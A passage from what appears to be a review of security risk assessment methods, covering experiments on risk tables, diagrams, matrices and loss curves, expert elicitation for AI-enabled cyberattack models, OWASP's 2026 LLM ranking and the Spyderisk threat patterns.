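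Some of the 52 other threats might have been real ones that the experts overlooked. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the experts' list complete or correct, and recommend further analysis of any model that a non-expert produces with the tool. Because the same experts wrote the list and judged the participants' work, any blind spot they shared would have affected both.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) instead checks results against applications that programmers have deliberately built with known weaknesses. An assessor who overlooks one of these weaknesses has missed a real problem, even if a panel of experts would not have listed it. But the assessor may also find a genuine threat that the programmers did not intend, so a list of known weaknesses cannot show which of the other findings are wrong.

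## Experiments on readers: tables, diagrams, coloured grids and loss curves

People who act on a security risk assessment often had no part in making it. A manager at the online retailer might have twenty minutes before a budget meeting to read a table, a diagram or a coloured grid. The manager may like the display without understanding it, or understand it and still make a poor decision. Researchers who test these displays therefore need to state whether they measured how much readers liked them, how well readers understood them or how good the resulting decisions were.

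### A table against a diagram

Industry standards mostly present risks in tables, while many academic methods use diagrams. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues) compared the two formats in studies with 69 and 83 participants, nearly all students or recent graduates. They read assessments of a healthcare information network and an online banking service, neither of which contained AI.

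The tables followed a NIST template, with extra columns for the impact, the asset and the controls. Each row described one attack from left to right. In one row, a cyber criminal sends phishing emails and captures users' login details, which leads to unauthorised access and severe harm to the confidentiality of data. The diagrams used CORAS, a method that shows attackers, vulnerabilities, incidents and assets as icons connected by lines. The cyber criminal appeared once in the diagram, with several paths leading away, but in every relevant row of the table. The designers of CORAS drew the diagrams and helped check that the tables contained the same information, so the diagrams were unlikely to be poor examples of the method.

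Participants had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions. In the first study each person used one format, and in the second each used both formats, on different systems. The researchers measured a question's complexity by adding up the items it names, the relationships the reader must follow and the judgements the reader must make. A question about which assets unauthorised access can harm scores 2, for one item and one relationship. A question about the highest consequence for data confidentiality that a cyber criminal or a hacker can cause scores 6, for three items, two relationships and one judgement, which consequence is highest. Questions that scored 2 counted as simple and the rest as complex.

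Many questions had several correct answers, so the researchers used two measures:

Precision = correct items in the answer / all items in the answer

Recall = correct items in the answer / all correct items

Suppose an assessment lists four controls against refund fraud. A manager asked to name them gives three answers, two of them correct. Precision is 2/3, or 67%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%. Low precision could lead the manager to pay for irrelevant controls, and low recall could lead the manager to overlook useful ones. The F-measure combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 57% here.

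| Study | Measure | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 participants | Precision | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 69 participants | Recall | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 83 participants | Precision | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 83 participants | Recall | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Tables did better than diagrams on both measures, with the larger difference in recall. In the second study, people using a diagram missed about a third of the correct items, while people using a table missed about an eighth. Average F-measures in the two studies were higher for tables on complex questions (0.82 and 0.89) than for diagrams on simple ones (0.80 and 0.76).

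These experiments tested understanding and provide little evidence about which format readers prefer. Labunets and colleagues report that participants found the two formats equally easy to use, but the published averages and standard deviations for the two are identical to two decimal places on all eight statements in both studies. Different people used each format in the first study, so a copying error is far more likely than a tie. In the team's earlier experiments, where students carried out whole assessments, participants considered graphical methods more effective than textual ones, even though the two produced similar results.

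### Why diagrams should have won

The result was surprising given Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit, which holds that people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches the task. Tables suit looking up particular values, such as when a train leaves, and graphs suit seeing how things relate, such as where two train lines meet. All of the questions about security risks concerned relationships, so diagrams should have had the advantage. The researchers expected this too, and their team had invented a well-known graphical method for security.

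Labunets and colleagues kept the theory but dropped the assumption that only graphs show relationships. A row in a table also connects an attacker to a vulnerability, an incident and an asset. A reader looking for one consequence of an attack moves from left to right in either format. A reader looking for all of them in a diagram has to return to each fork and follow the next branch, and will miss an answer if they forget a fork. In a table, the reader finds each mention of the attacker in one column and reads across, so there are more places to look but each step is easy. This difference would explain why diagrams did worse mainly on recall.

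The researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, tables should lose their lead when no single row contains enough of the answer, such as when a manager asks which vulnerability lies on every route to the customer database. These studies included no such questions. The tables' lead in F-measure was smaller on complex questions than on simple ones (0.09 compared with 0.14 in the first study, and 0.16 compared with 0.17 in the second), but the researchers found no significant interaction between format and complexity.

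### Adding labels to the diagram

The comparison may have been unfair to diagrams, because the questions used terms such as "unwanted incident". These terms appeared in the table's column headings, whereas readers of the diagram had to remember what each icon meant. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, therefore added a third format, a diagram of plain boxes with written labels instead of icons. They tested it on 61 professionals from 11 countries, with an average of nearly ten years' work experience. The assessment again concerned online banking and involved no AI.

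| Format | Readers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 21 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diagram with labels | 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Diagram with icons | 20 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Labels seem to help, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The difference in recall between the two diagrams had a p-value of 0.04, above the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers set to account for making three comparisons. They report no significant difference in precision between the diagrams either. They argue for labels partly because a test found the labelled diagram equivalent to the table in precision, within a margin of 0.12. The evidence that the table gives better recall than either diagram is much stronger.

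In this experiment, five of the 12 questions given to people with diagrams mistakenly used terms from the table, so the researchers discarded those questions for everyone. The faulty questions may still have confused those people or used up their time, lowering their scores on the other seven. That could have widened the gap between the table and the diagrams, but it could hardly explain the similar gap in the earlier studies.

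Being able to search the document does not explain the table's lead, because about 70% of participants used search whether they had tables or icon diagrams. Only 30% of those with labelled diagrams used it, perhaps because the labels let them find things by eye.

A table is therefore the safer choice for a reader who needs to extract facts from a finished assessment. This does not contradict Schneider and colleagues' finding that adding a data flow diagram helped students understand a system, because the readers here had only one format or the other and were trying to retrieve someone else's conclusions.

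### Numbering the axes of a matrix

Many readers misunderstand risk matrices, which can rank threats in the wrong order even when understood perfectly. One reason for the misunderstanding is that the steps along a matrix's axes are seldom equal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that adjacent bands on numerical axes typically differ by a factor of ten, but designers often number the bands 1 to 5, which makes the steps look equal.

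Suppose threats in each of the retailer's likelihood bands are five times as likely as those in the band below. One control would move refund fraud from band 5 to band 4, and another would move theft of order histories from band 2 to band 1. With the bands numbered 1 to 5, each control appears to lower the likelihood by one. If the bands are labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, the first control lowers it by 500 and the second by 4. If the two threats would do equal damage, the first control reduces expected damage by 125 times as much as the second.

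*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested such labels in the second of two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The risks were imaginary floods, not security or AI risks. In the main test, participants made 18 comparisons, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced more. For some questions, participants chose which risk to reduce, so the score covers simple decisions on paper as well as understanding.

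The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared three shapes of matrix with a short paragraph of text. Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.75. Only the matrix whose cells grew towards the top right did significantly better than the text, and the improvement was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied three things: the format, the numbers on the scales, and whether the explanation of each band was in a separate key or part of the display. These are the average scores out of 18:

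| Scale labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | In the display | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | In the display | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Part of this gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer almost directly from the new labels. Most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

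The labels mattered much more than the grid. Plain text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, almost as high as the best matrix. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet for practitioners by Sutherland and Protopopescu, promotes the matrix with both growing cells and the new labels, and the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used this shape. But an organisation could get nearly all the benefit by renumbering the matrix it already has.

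In the second experiment, 35% of participants preferred the more effective labels, from 1 to 625, while 42% preferred those from 1 to 5 and the rest had no preference. Participants tended to prefer whichever format they had just used, so familiarity may reduce some of the resistance to the 1 to 625 labels. An organisation that chose its matrix by asking staff which one looked best could easily pick the less effective one.

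Even with the best design, people got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong, and they saw only one or two risks at a time, while a security manager might face thirty. Experienced users may also react differently, since people already familiar with risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design.

### Colour

Colour can influence decisions as well as understanding. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that coloured cells biased people towards moving risks from one colour to another. For example, a manager might pay for a control that turns a minor threat from yellow to green, and reject one that removes far more risk but leaves a serious threat red. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, so choosing numerate readers may not prevent it. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform rather than persuade, but does not give the number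 of participants in the colour studies or the size of the bias.

The bias concerns boundaries between colours. Whether red alarms people is a separate question. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments, found that background hue had mixed and often unclear effects on impulsive and risky decisions.

Replacing several colours with shades of one colour may cause other problems. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) presents evidence for a "dark-is-more" bias, in which people take darker areas to mean greater risk. In the earlier study that it followed up, people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a display used transparency to show levels of risk. A designer who uses shading should at least use the darkest shade for the highest risk.

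### "Likely" or 60%?

Many assessments give likelihood only in words. Sutherland and colleagues cite intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. If the retailer's refund fraud would cost £40,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from £8,000 to £32,000. Two managers could agree that the fraud is a serious possibility but disagree about whether a £15,000 control is worthwhile, without realising that they have different probabilities in mind.

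The severity of an event can also affect how people describe its likelihood. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a case study of Southeast Asian weather forecasters, examined whether they would give a severe event a higher likelihood category than an equally probable minor one. As its title indicates, severity did influence the likelihoods they communicated. If an assessor similarly calls a data leak "likely" partly because it would be disastrous, a reader who then combines likelihood with impact counts the severity twice.

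Better wording may help a little. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) reports a survey of people with workplace safety experience about row and column headings. The results largely confirmed earlier recommendations for severity and likelihood terms, but led the researchers to recommend better terms for probability. Even when readers can rank the terms correctly, they may not know whether "likely" means 40% or 90%. An assessor can make this clear by printing the range beside the word.

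Numbers can confuse readers too. More people misjudge which of two risks is greater when the figures are "1 in 100" and "1 in 500" than when both have the same denominator, such as "5 in 500" and "1 in 500". Sutherland and colleagues therefore changed their materials between the two experiments. They also concede that exact-looking numbers can make a rough estimate seem precise, but argue that vague words are more dangerous. Their argument is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it, because every version gave the likelihoods in numbers.

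### How to read a loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve covers the whole range of possible losses, whereas a single probability leaves out how large the loss might be. The horizontal axis shows an amount of money, and the vertical axis shows the chance of losing more than that amount in a stated period. The curve never rises from left to right, because losing more than £2 million can't be more likely than losing more than £1 million.

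Three points from the simulation for the Swiss law company show how to read such a curve, although the simulation's figures for customer losses look too high. Over ten years, the simulated company has an 80% chance of losing more than CHF 1.18 million, a 50% chance of losing more than CHF 1.82 million and a 20% chance of losing more than CHF 2.67 million. The 20% is the chance of any loss above CHF 2.67 million, not of a loss of exactly that amount, so CHF 2.67 million is not an upper limit.

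The company's managers can compare the curve with the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose they would tolerate a 10% chance of losing more than CHF 2 million. At CHF 2 million, the curve is between 20% and 50%, so the risk is too high. They could set limits for other amounts too and draw them as a second line. Wherever the loss curve is above that line, they need more controls, insurance or a different plan.

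A loss curve can also distinguish threats that have the same average loss. If one threat costs £10,000 every year and another has a 1% chance each year of costing £1 million, both have an expected annual loss of £10,000, which is the area under each curve on linear axes. The first curve stays at 100% up to £10,000 and then drops to zero, while the second stays at 1% up to £1 million. A small firm could absorb the first loss but might not survive the second.

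Neither Labunets and colleagues nor Sutherland and colleagues tested whether managers would read such a curve correctly. The closest evidence in their papers is a survey of professional ecologists in the United States, cited by Sutherland and colleagues. Only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93% for ordinary scales. Loss curves often have a logarithmic money axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so that small and large losses fit on one chart. An assessor could reduce the risk of misreading by writing out two or three points in words beneath the curve, such as "a one in five chance of losing more than CHF 2.67 million".

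### A display of AI risks for the public

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024), in *Atlas of AI Risks*, tested an interactive web page that presents AI risks in general, including surveillance and job losses. It is not a security assessment. Each dot on the page represents one use of a technology. The test version showed 138 uses of facial recognition, from unlocking phones to tracking people in public places. A short guided story introduced them, and readers could then click on a dot to see the benefits, risks and mitigations of that use.

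Bogucka and colleagues randomly assigned 140 people in the United States, half to the Atlas and half to a dashboard modelled on an existing display of AI incidents. The Atlas scored 68 on the System Usability Scale, about average for products in general, and the dashboard scored 50. People also found the Atlas more attractive and spent longer exploring it. The researchers interpret the extra time as engagement, which may be right for a curious member of the public, but it would be a drawback for a manager with twenty minutes before a meeting.

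Of the participants who used the Atlas, 53% agreed that it had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits of facial recognition, compared with 32% of those who used the dashboard. This measures how well people felt they understood, which can mislead, as it did in the ThreatFinderAI workshop. The dashboard also presented risks and benefits in a less balanced way, so the Atlas may have done better because of its content rather than its design.

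A clear display can also pass on mistakes. A language model wrote the descriptions in the Atlas, and reviewers judged 93% of the risks, 95% of the mitigations and 82% of the benefits to be correct. Agreement between reviewers was only fair for risks and mitigations and moderate for benefits, so these percentages are uncertain.

Bogucka and colleagues collected material that could have shown whether the Atlas improved people's decisions. Each participant wrote to policymakers before and after using the display, asking them to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. Independent judges could have scored the two letters for factual accuracy and sound reasoning without knowing which display the writer had seen. The published results include no such scores, so they show that people liked the Atlas more and felt better informed, but not that they understood the risks better or made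 better choices.

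## Eliciting judgements from stakeholders and experts

Risk matrices and loss curves both require estimates of how likely an attack is and how much loss it would cause. Car insurers can base such estimates on decades of claims, but assessors of AI systems usually have to ask stakeholders or experts.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the uncertainty about AI risk to a lack of historical data and to the way developers make advanced systems. Engineers know what each part of a jet engine is for, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers fitted to data, so nobody can calculate its failure rate from its design. Data on ordinary cybercrime are patchy too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers reveal little about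 failed attacks, that victims may hide breaches to protect their reputations, and that figures more than a year old may no longer apply. Even if the online retailer had good records of refund fraud, those records might describe a model that the supplier has since replaced.

### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining estimates, and the uncertainty around them, when data are scarce. In the Delphi method, a common form, experts answer in rounds and learn about each other's answers between rounds. Murray and colleagues used a version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

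The organiser starts with a precise question. Experts may each interpret "How bad would refund fraud be?" differently. A better question is "How much would the retailer lose before staff stopped the first successful refund fraud?", provided everyone knows which controls to assume.

The experts first answer separately, because in a meeting people tend to move their answers towards the first number mentioned, especially if it comes from the boss. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Experts are often overconfident when asked directly for a range they are 90% sure of, and letting them choose the range before stating their confidence is meant to reduce this.

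Next, the experts discuss their reasons. One expert's estimate might be far above the rest because that expert expects fraudsters to share the trick online, which the others hadn't considered. Or the high estimate might come from someone who doesn't know that staff check refunds every evening. The experts then revise their estimates privately. They don't have to agree, and the organiser combines the revised estimates.

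### Combining three experts' ranges

Suppose three experts still disagree about the refund question after both rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each is certain the loss lies within their range and considers every amount in it equally likely. The last row gives each expert a weight of one third.

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Average | Chance of losing over £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
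| Fraud analyst | £20,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 | 0% |
| Head of customer service | £30,000 | £50,000 | £40,000 | 0% |
| Security tester | £50,000 | £350,000 | £200,000 | 50% |
| Combined | £20,000 | £350,000 | £90,000 | 17% |

If the assessor reports only the average, the manager will plan for a loss of about £90,000. Two of the three experts consider a loss of that size impossible, and the combined chance of a loss between £60,000 and £120,000 is only about 7%. A retailer with £200,000 in reserve would seem safe, although its chance of losing more than that is one in six under the combined estimate.

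Averaging the limits is no better, because it gives a range of about £33,000 to £147,000. That rules out any loss above £150,000, while the combined estimate gives such a loss a 22% chance. The assessor should therefore combine the experts' whole distributions and also show their separate ranges. The one in six chance comes entirely from the security tester's estimate, and a manager who sees this can ask the tester to justify it before buying insurance.

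Giving every expert equal weight is also a choice. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, which means checking how well experts' stated confidence matches their record. If the ranges an expert is 90% confident in contain the right answer only half the time, an organiser could give that expert less weight. But the organiser can check this only on questions with known answers, and an expert who does well on last year's phishing figures may not do well on a new kind of attack on language models.

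### A model of attacks made with AI

Murray and colleagues applied structured elicitation on a much larger scale. Their approach comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which industries such as nuclear power use to break a possible accident into events, estimate the probability of each and calculate the overall risk. This method uses event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an event, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes.

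The model concerns people who use AI to attack ordinary organisations, so the results don't measure the security of any chatbot or other AI system. The work has six steps.

The researchers first chose nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, keeping only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The scenarios range from hobbyists sending phishing emails to elite state hackers stealing secrets, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

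Second, they built a model of each scenario from four factors:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 in damage, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises every factor by 20%, the loss rises to about $41 million, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Modest changes or errors in several factors can therefore have a large effect on the result.

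To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every included tactic does. They decided against drawing detailed attack trees for particular networks because they thought these would require too many estimates and would not represent other networks. Instead, they asked experts for one probability per tactic, even when an attacker would use the tactic several times. This reduces the number of questions but makes each one harder, because the expert has to imagine all those uses and combine them mentally. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the estimates worse.

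The third step was to estimate a baseline for each scenario, meaning the risk if AI gave attackers no significant help. The figures came from sources such as security companies, police and government agencies, and one expert reviewed each baseline model.

Fourth, the researchers chose two sets of tests as indicators of what AI can do: Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty so that an expert could answer questions such as "If an AI can solve every task up to this one, how many attempts will each attacker make in a year?"

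The fifth step was to collect the estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which had ten factors and five levels of AI capability. Each expert was therefore asked for up to 50 estimates per round, with a range and reasons for each. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) led an online discussion. Collecting estimates this way takes weeks or months, so the researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios.

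Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. In each run, the program chose one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's answers, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect severe damage. If the program took each factor from a different expert, one person's optimism would often cancel another's pessimism, and the total would look more certain than it is.

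### Human and simulated experts

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which may explain part of the difference. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI tasks became harder.

Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as one might expect from people who recognise that they could be wrong. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seem to have adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly at all. These correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. Some experts also made clear mistakes. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked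 the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

The researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of security specialists with different backgrounds. On the scenario that both the human and simulated experts assessed, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies the factors, so if three quantities are each 30% too low, the total is about 66% too low. The human experts' answers implied much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts' answers did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

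The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is only weak evidence that they were right, because all five personas ran on the same model and their opinions were hardly independent. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, even though, according to the prompt, it could do everything the weaker one could.

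### What the model found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. An AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised the risk significantly further. AI didn't consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the lower of the two capability levels is out of date.

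The seven out of nine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The largest increase at the October 2025 level was for phishing by hobbyists. Only simulated experts assessed that scenario, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing mainly requires.

The two exceptions were espionage by elite state groups and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI seemed to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead such attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause, which is that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The model calculates the average of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

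Average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 100, with a range from 50 to 750. The average is (50 + 4 × 100 + 750) / 6 = 200. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help attackers slightly might answer 110, with a range from 80 to 140, which gives an average of 110. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the average has fallen by 45% because the expert left out the small chance of a very large number of attacks. Much of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

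For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts' distribution had such a long upper tail that the average loss with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision makers may prefer a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of exceeding a given loss.

They describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They did not model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that no safeguards would stop attackers from using an AI's full abilities. Both choices probably push the estimates up, but experts may have pulled them down by giving too little weight to rare disasters, which are hard to judge intuitively. The main benefit the researchers claim for publishing figures is that critics can identify exactly which estimate they disagree with, which makes the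 assessment more traceable.

### What carries over to attacks on AI systems

The procedure, particularly its practice of tying each estimate to something measurable, might help the retailer decide whether to launch its assistant, although none of the loss figures would. Testers could try 200 hidden instructions on the assistant and count how many succeed. Experts could then estimate the annual loss from refund fraud if 1%, 10% or 50% of the attempts worked. Whenever the supplier changed the model, the testers could repeat the attempts and look up the corresponding estimate without consulting the experts again.

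This would suit a system that changes every few months, but estimating losses from the test results would still require judgement. A fraudster might use tricks that the testers hadn't thought of, or ignore the retailer altogether. The retailer would also have no equivalent of the baseline, because it has no record of refund fraud from before it had an assistant that could pay refunds.

### The Lancaster workshops

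Few small companies could persuade nine experts to make 50 estimates each. *A Lot Less Likely Than I Thought*, by Weir, Dyson and Prince, presents a half-day procedure designed for such companies, which needs no security specialist. The participants mostly worked on health apps and connected health devices, and the study did not deal with AI.

In the workshop, the researchers supply likelihoods from statistics, and the participants judge the impact on their own product. Each likelihood comes on an illustrated card with a short story, such as one about activists who hijack poorly protected devices to attack other organisations. "Random ransomware" is common, affecting 10% of companies a year; "disgruntled employee" is infrequent, at 1%; and "professional fraudsters" is rare, at 0.1%.

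Weir and colleagues found hardly any public figures of this kind, so they calculated their own from a UK government survey with over 400 interviews at health organisations and from incident reports to the UK's data protection regulator. Only about 2% of the organisations that lost money had reported an incident to the regulator, so they scaled up the number of reports accordingly. When the two sources gave different likelihoods for a criminal attack, they took the geometric mean and rounded it to the nearest power of ten. For example, 4% and 0.5% have a geometric mean of about 1.4%, which becomes 1%.

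The researchers call these figures objective but describe the calculations as doubtful. They had to assume that all risks within a survey category were equally likely, and two people sorting risks into the regulator's categories agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.5). Rounding to powers of ten at least avoids false precision.

The workshop participants first agree what counts as a low, medium or high loss. They then go through the cards, write down similar risks to their own product and rate the impact of each. One team defined a medium loss as £100,000 to £1 million, so a 1% likelihood of such a loss meant an expected loss of £1,000 to £10,000 a year, which a product manager could compare with the value of a new feature. Finally, they discuss how to make such assessments part of their normal work.

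The researchers ran six trials with 26 participants in total and revised the materials after the first two. Likelihoods such as "once in 500 years" had confused people, so the researchers changed the cards to use wording such as "1 in 1000 companies each year". They also removed calculations that had put people off, and asked participants to write down their own ideas because some had treated the cards as a complete list.

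Nineteen people completed a survey afterwards, and most felt they had discovered something new. One estimated that about 90% of the threats were new to them, and another had thought the risks were much more likely than they were. A company that already met the strict requirements of the UK's National Health Service found no new risks, while start-ups gained the most. Hardly any group made plans to use the method again.

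The workshops show that a team without specialists can produce a ranked list of risks in two to three hours. They don't show whether the lists were right, because nobody compared the lists with an expert assessment or with later incidents. No comparison group used cards without likelihoods, so it's also unclear how much the statistics added to the stories. The researchers expect that offering the workshop for free and being in the room made the survey answers too favourable.

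The method would be harder to copy for AI systems than the cards. An industry average can be a reasonable starting point for estimating the likelihood of ransomware, which hits many companies in much the same way. But the likelihood of refund fraud through an AI assistant depends heavily on what that assistant is allowed to do, and few companies have run one for long.

### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

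Earlier editions of the OWASP list for language model applications relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP tested that judgement against recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's founder Steve Wilson, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign a category. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

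The project's leaders explained that one unusual year of incidents should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a large gap between the two should be able to move an entry. The vote and the incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency, which climbed from sixth place to third. They disagreed most about two other threats:

- Prompt injection came first in the vote, but incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten.
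- Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as the widest gap in the list. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

When the vote and the incidents disagree, the weights largely determine which threat ranks higher. Suppose both sources score threats from 0 to 1, and one threat gets 1 from the vote and 0 from the incidents, while another gets 0.2 and 1. With OWASP's weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for incidents, the first threat scores 0.75 and the second 0.40. With equal weights, the second would lead by 0.6 to 0.5. The second threat ranks higher once incidents count for more than about 44%, and calculation cannot determine whether they should.

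According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to teams working hard to prevent them, so that fewer successful cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same reasoning could explain why almost any threat that experts fear is missing from the records. Evidence that incidents are more frequent where defences are weak would make the explanation more convincing. A simpler possible explanation is that incidents are classified by their visible result instead of their cause. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant reveal a customer's address, for example, a classifier might file the incident under disclosure instead of injection.

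A count of incidents also ignores how much each one cost, so the disagreements are probably more useful to the retailer than the final order. They give it a reason to check what happens when the assistant is simply wrong, a problem its security staff might not have listed.

### Whose judgement counts

Who responds can affect the result as much as the procedure does. OWASP's vote represents practitioners who work on AI security, not the customers whose data the systems hold. A ranking also omits the reasons of people who disagree with it. For example, someone who reads only that excessive agency is third would not learn the view of Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, who told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency would limit its ability to find and close its own security gaps.

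Weir and colleagues cite earlier research in which security specialists were sometimes less successful than managers at identifying the important problems. Their own workshops also suggest that group discussions don't always bring out everyone's views. At one start-up, the developers left the discussion to the product owner, and some technical questions went unexplored. Collecting separate written estimates first would have made this less likely, but would have taken some extra time.

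Some disagreements are about facts, which discussion or better data may settle, and others are about how much a harm matters. In the workshops, participants from one company objected to putting a price on impact because a failure of their medical software could kill people. The retailer's finance manager might value the leak of one address at £500 in compensation, while a customer hiding from a violent former partner would see it as a threat to their life. Averaging these two answers would produce a number that represents neither person's view. The assessor can record both and let a manager decide openly whose loss takes priority. Murray and colleagues expressed all harm in dollars for simplicity, which makes scenarios comparable but hides this choice.

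Interviewing customers, patients or employees takes time, whereas a language model can simulate their answers in minutes. A hospital could prompt a model to assess a diagnostic tool first as a patient, then as a nurse and then as the manufacturer, and look for conflicts between the answers. This may well bring up concerns that a team of developers would have missed.

The obvious objection to simulating stakeholders is that no real patient has been consulted. Murray and colleagues argue that simulated experts need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they are so much faster and cheaper. That argument works for forecasts, which people can eventually check against events, but it is weaker for priorities, on which stakeholders themselves are the authority. A real nurse may also know that night staff share a login, which no general description of a nurse would include.

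The comparison between human and simulated experts is another reason for caution. The simulated experts varied less, and they differed most from the humans on the quantities that humans found hardest to estimate. If simulated stakeholders are also too uniform, they will hide the conflicts the hospital is looking for. The hospital could still use them to prepare interview questions, and it could check a few of their answers against those of real patients before relying on the rest.

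## Trials of automated and AI-assisted assessment

Language models can do much of an assessor's work and can also simulate the people an assessor would consult. Older software has automated parts of the assessor's work for years. The hope is that a program could find as many threats as a careful expert in far less time. Some tools use a fixed knowledge base in which specialists have recorded the circumstances that give rise to each threat. These tools give the same answer every time but can find only the threats the specialists recorded. Other tools send a description of the system to a language model and collect the threats it lists. A language model can handle unfamiliar systems, but it may invent threats, miss real ones or give a different answer when run again.

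### How Spyderisk finds threats

Spyderisk, from the University of Southampton, uses a knowledge base that originally covered mainly the security of computers connected to physical equipment. *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* (Senior and Taylor, 2025) extended it to AI systems.

The user draws the system as a set of assets joined by relations and enters how far each asset can be trusted. The program then compares the drawing with its matching patterns. Each pattern specifies the assets and relations that must be present, the property whose loss causes the threat, and the consequence. One pattern applies wherever an algorithm uses data to train a model. Its cause is a loss of integrity in the data, and its consequence is an unreliable algorithm. That consequence is the cause in another pattern, so the threats form a chain:

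1. Incorrect training data make the training algorithm unreliable.
2. The algorithm produces incorrect parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.
3. The incorrect parameters make the model unreliable.
4. The model makes inaccurate predictions.

The retailer could break this chain by validating the model before use, provided the validation detects the incorrect parameters.

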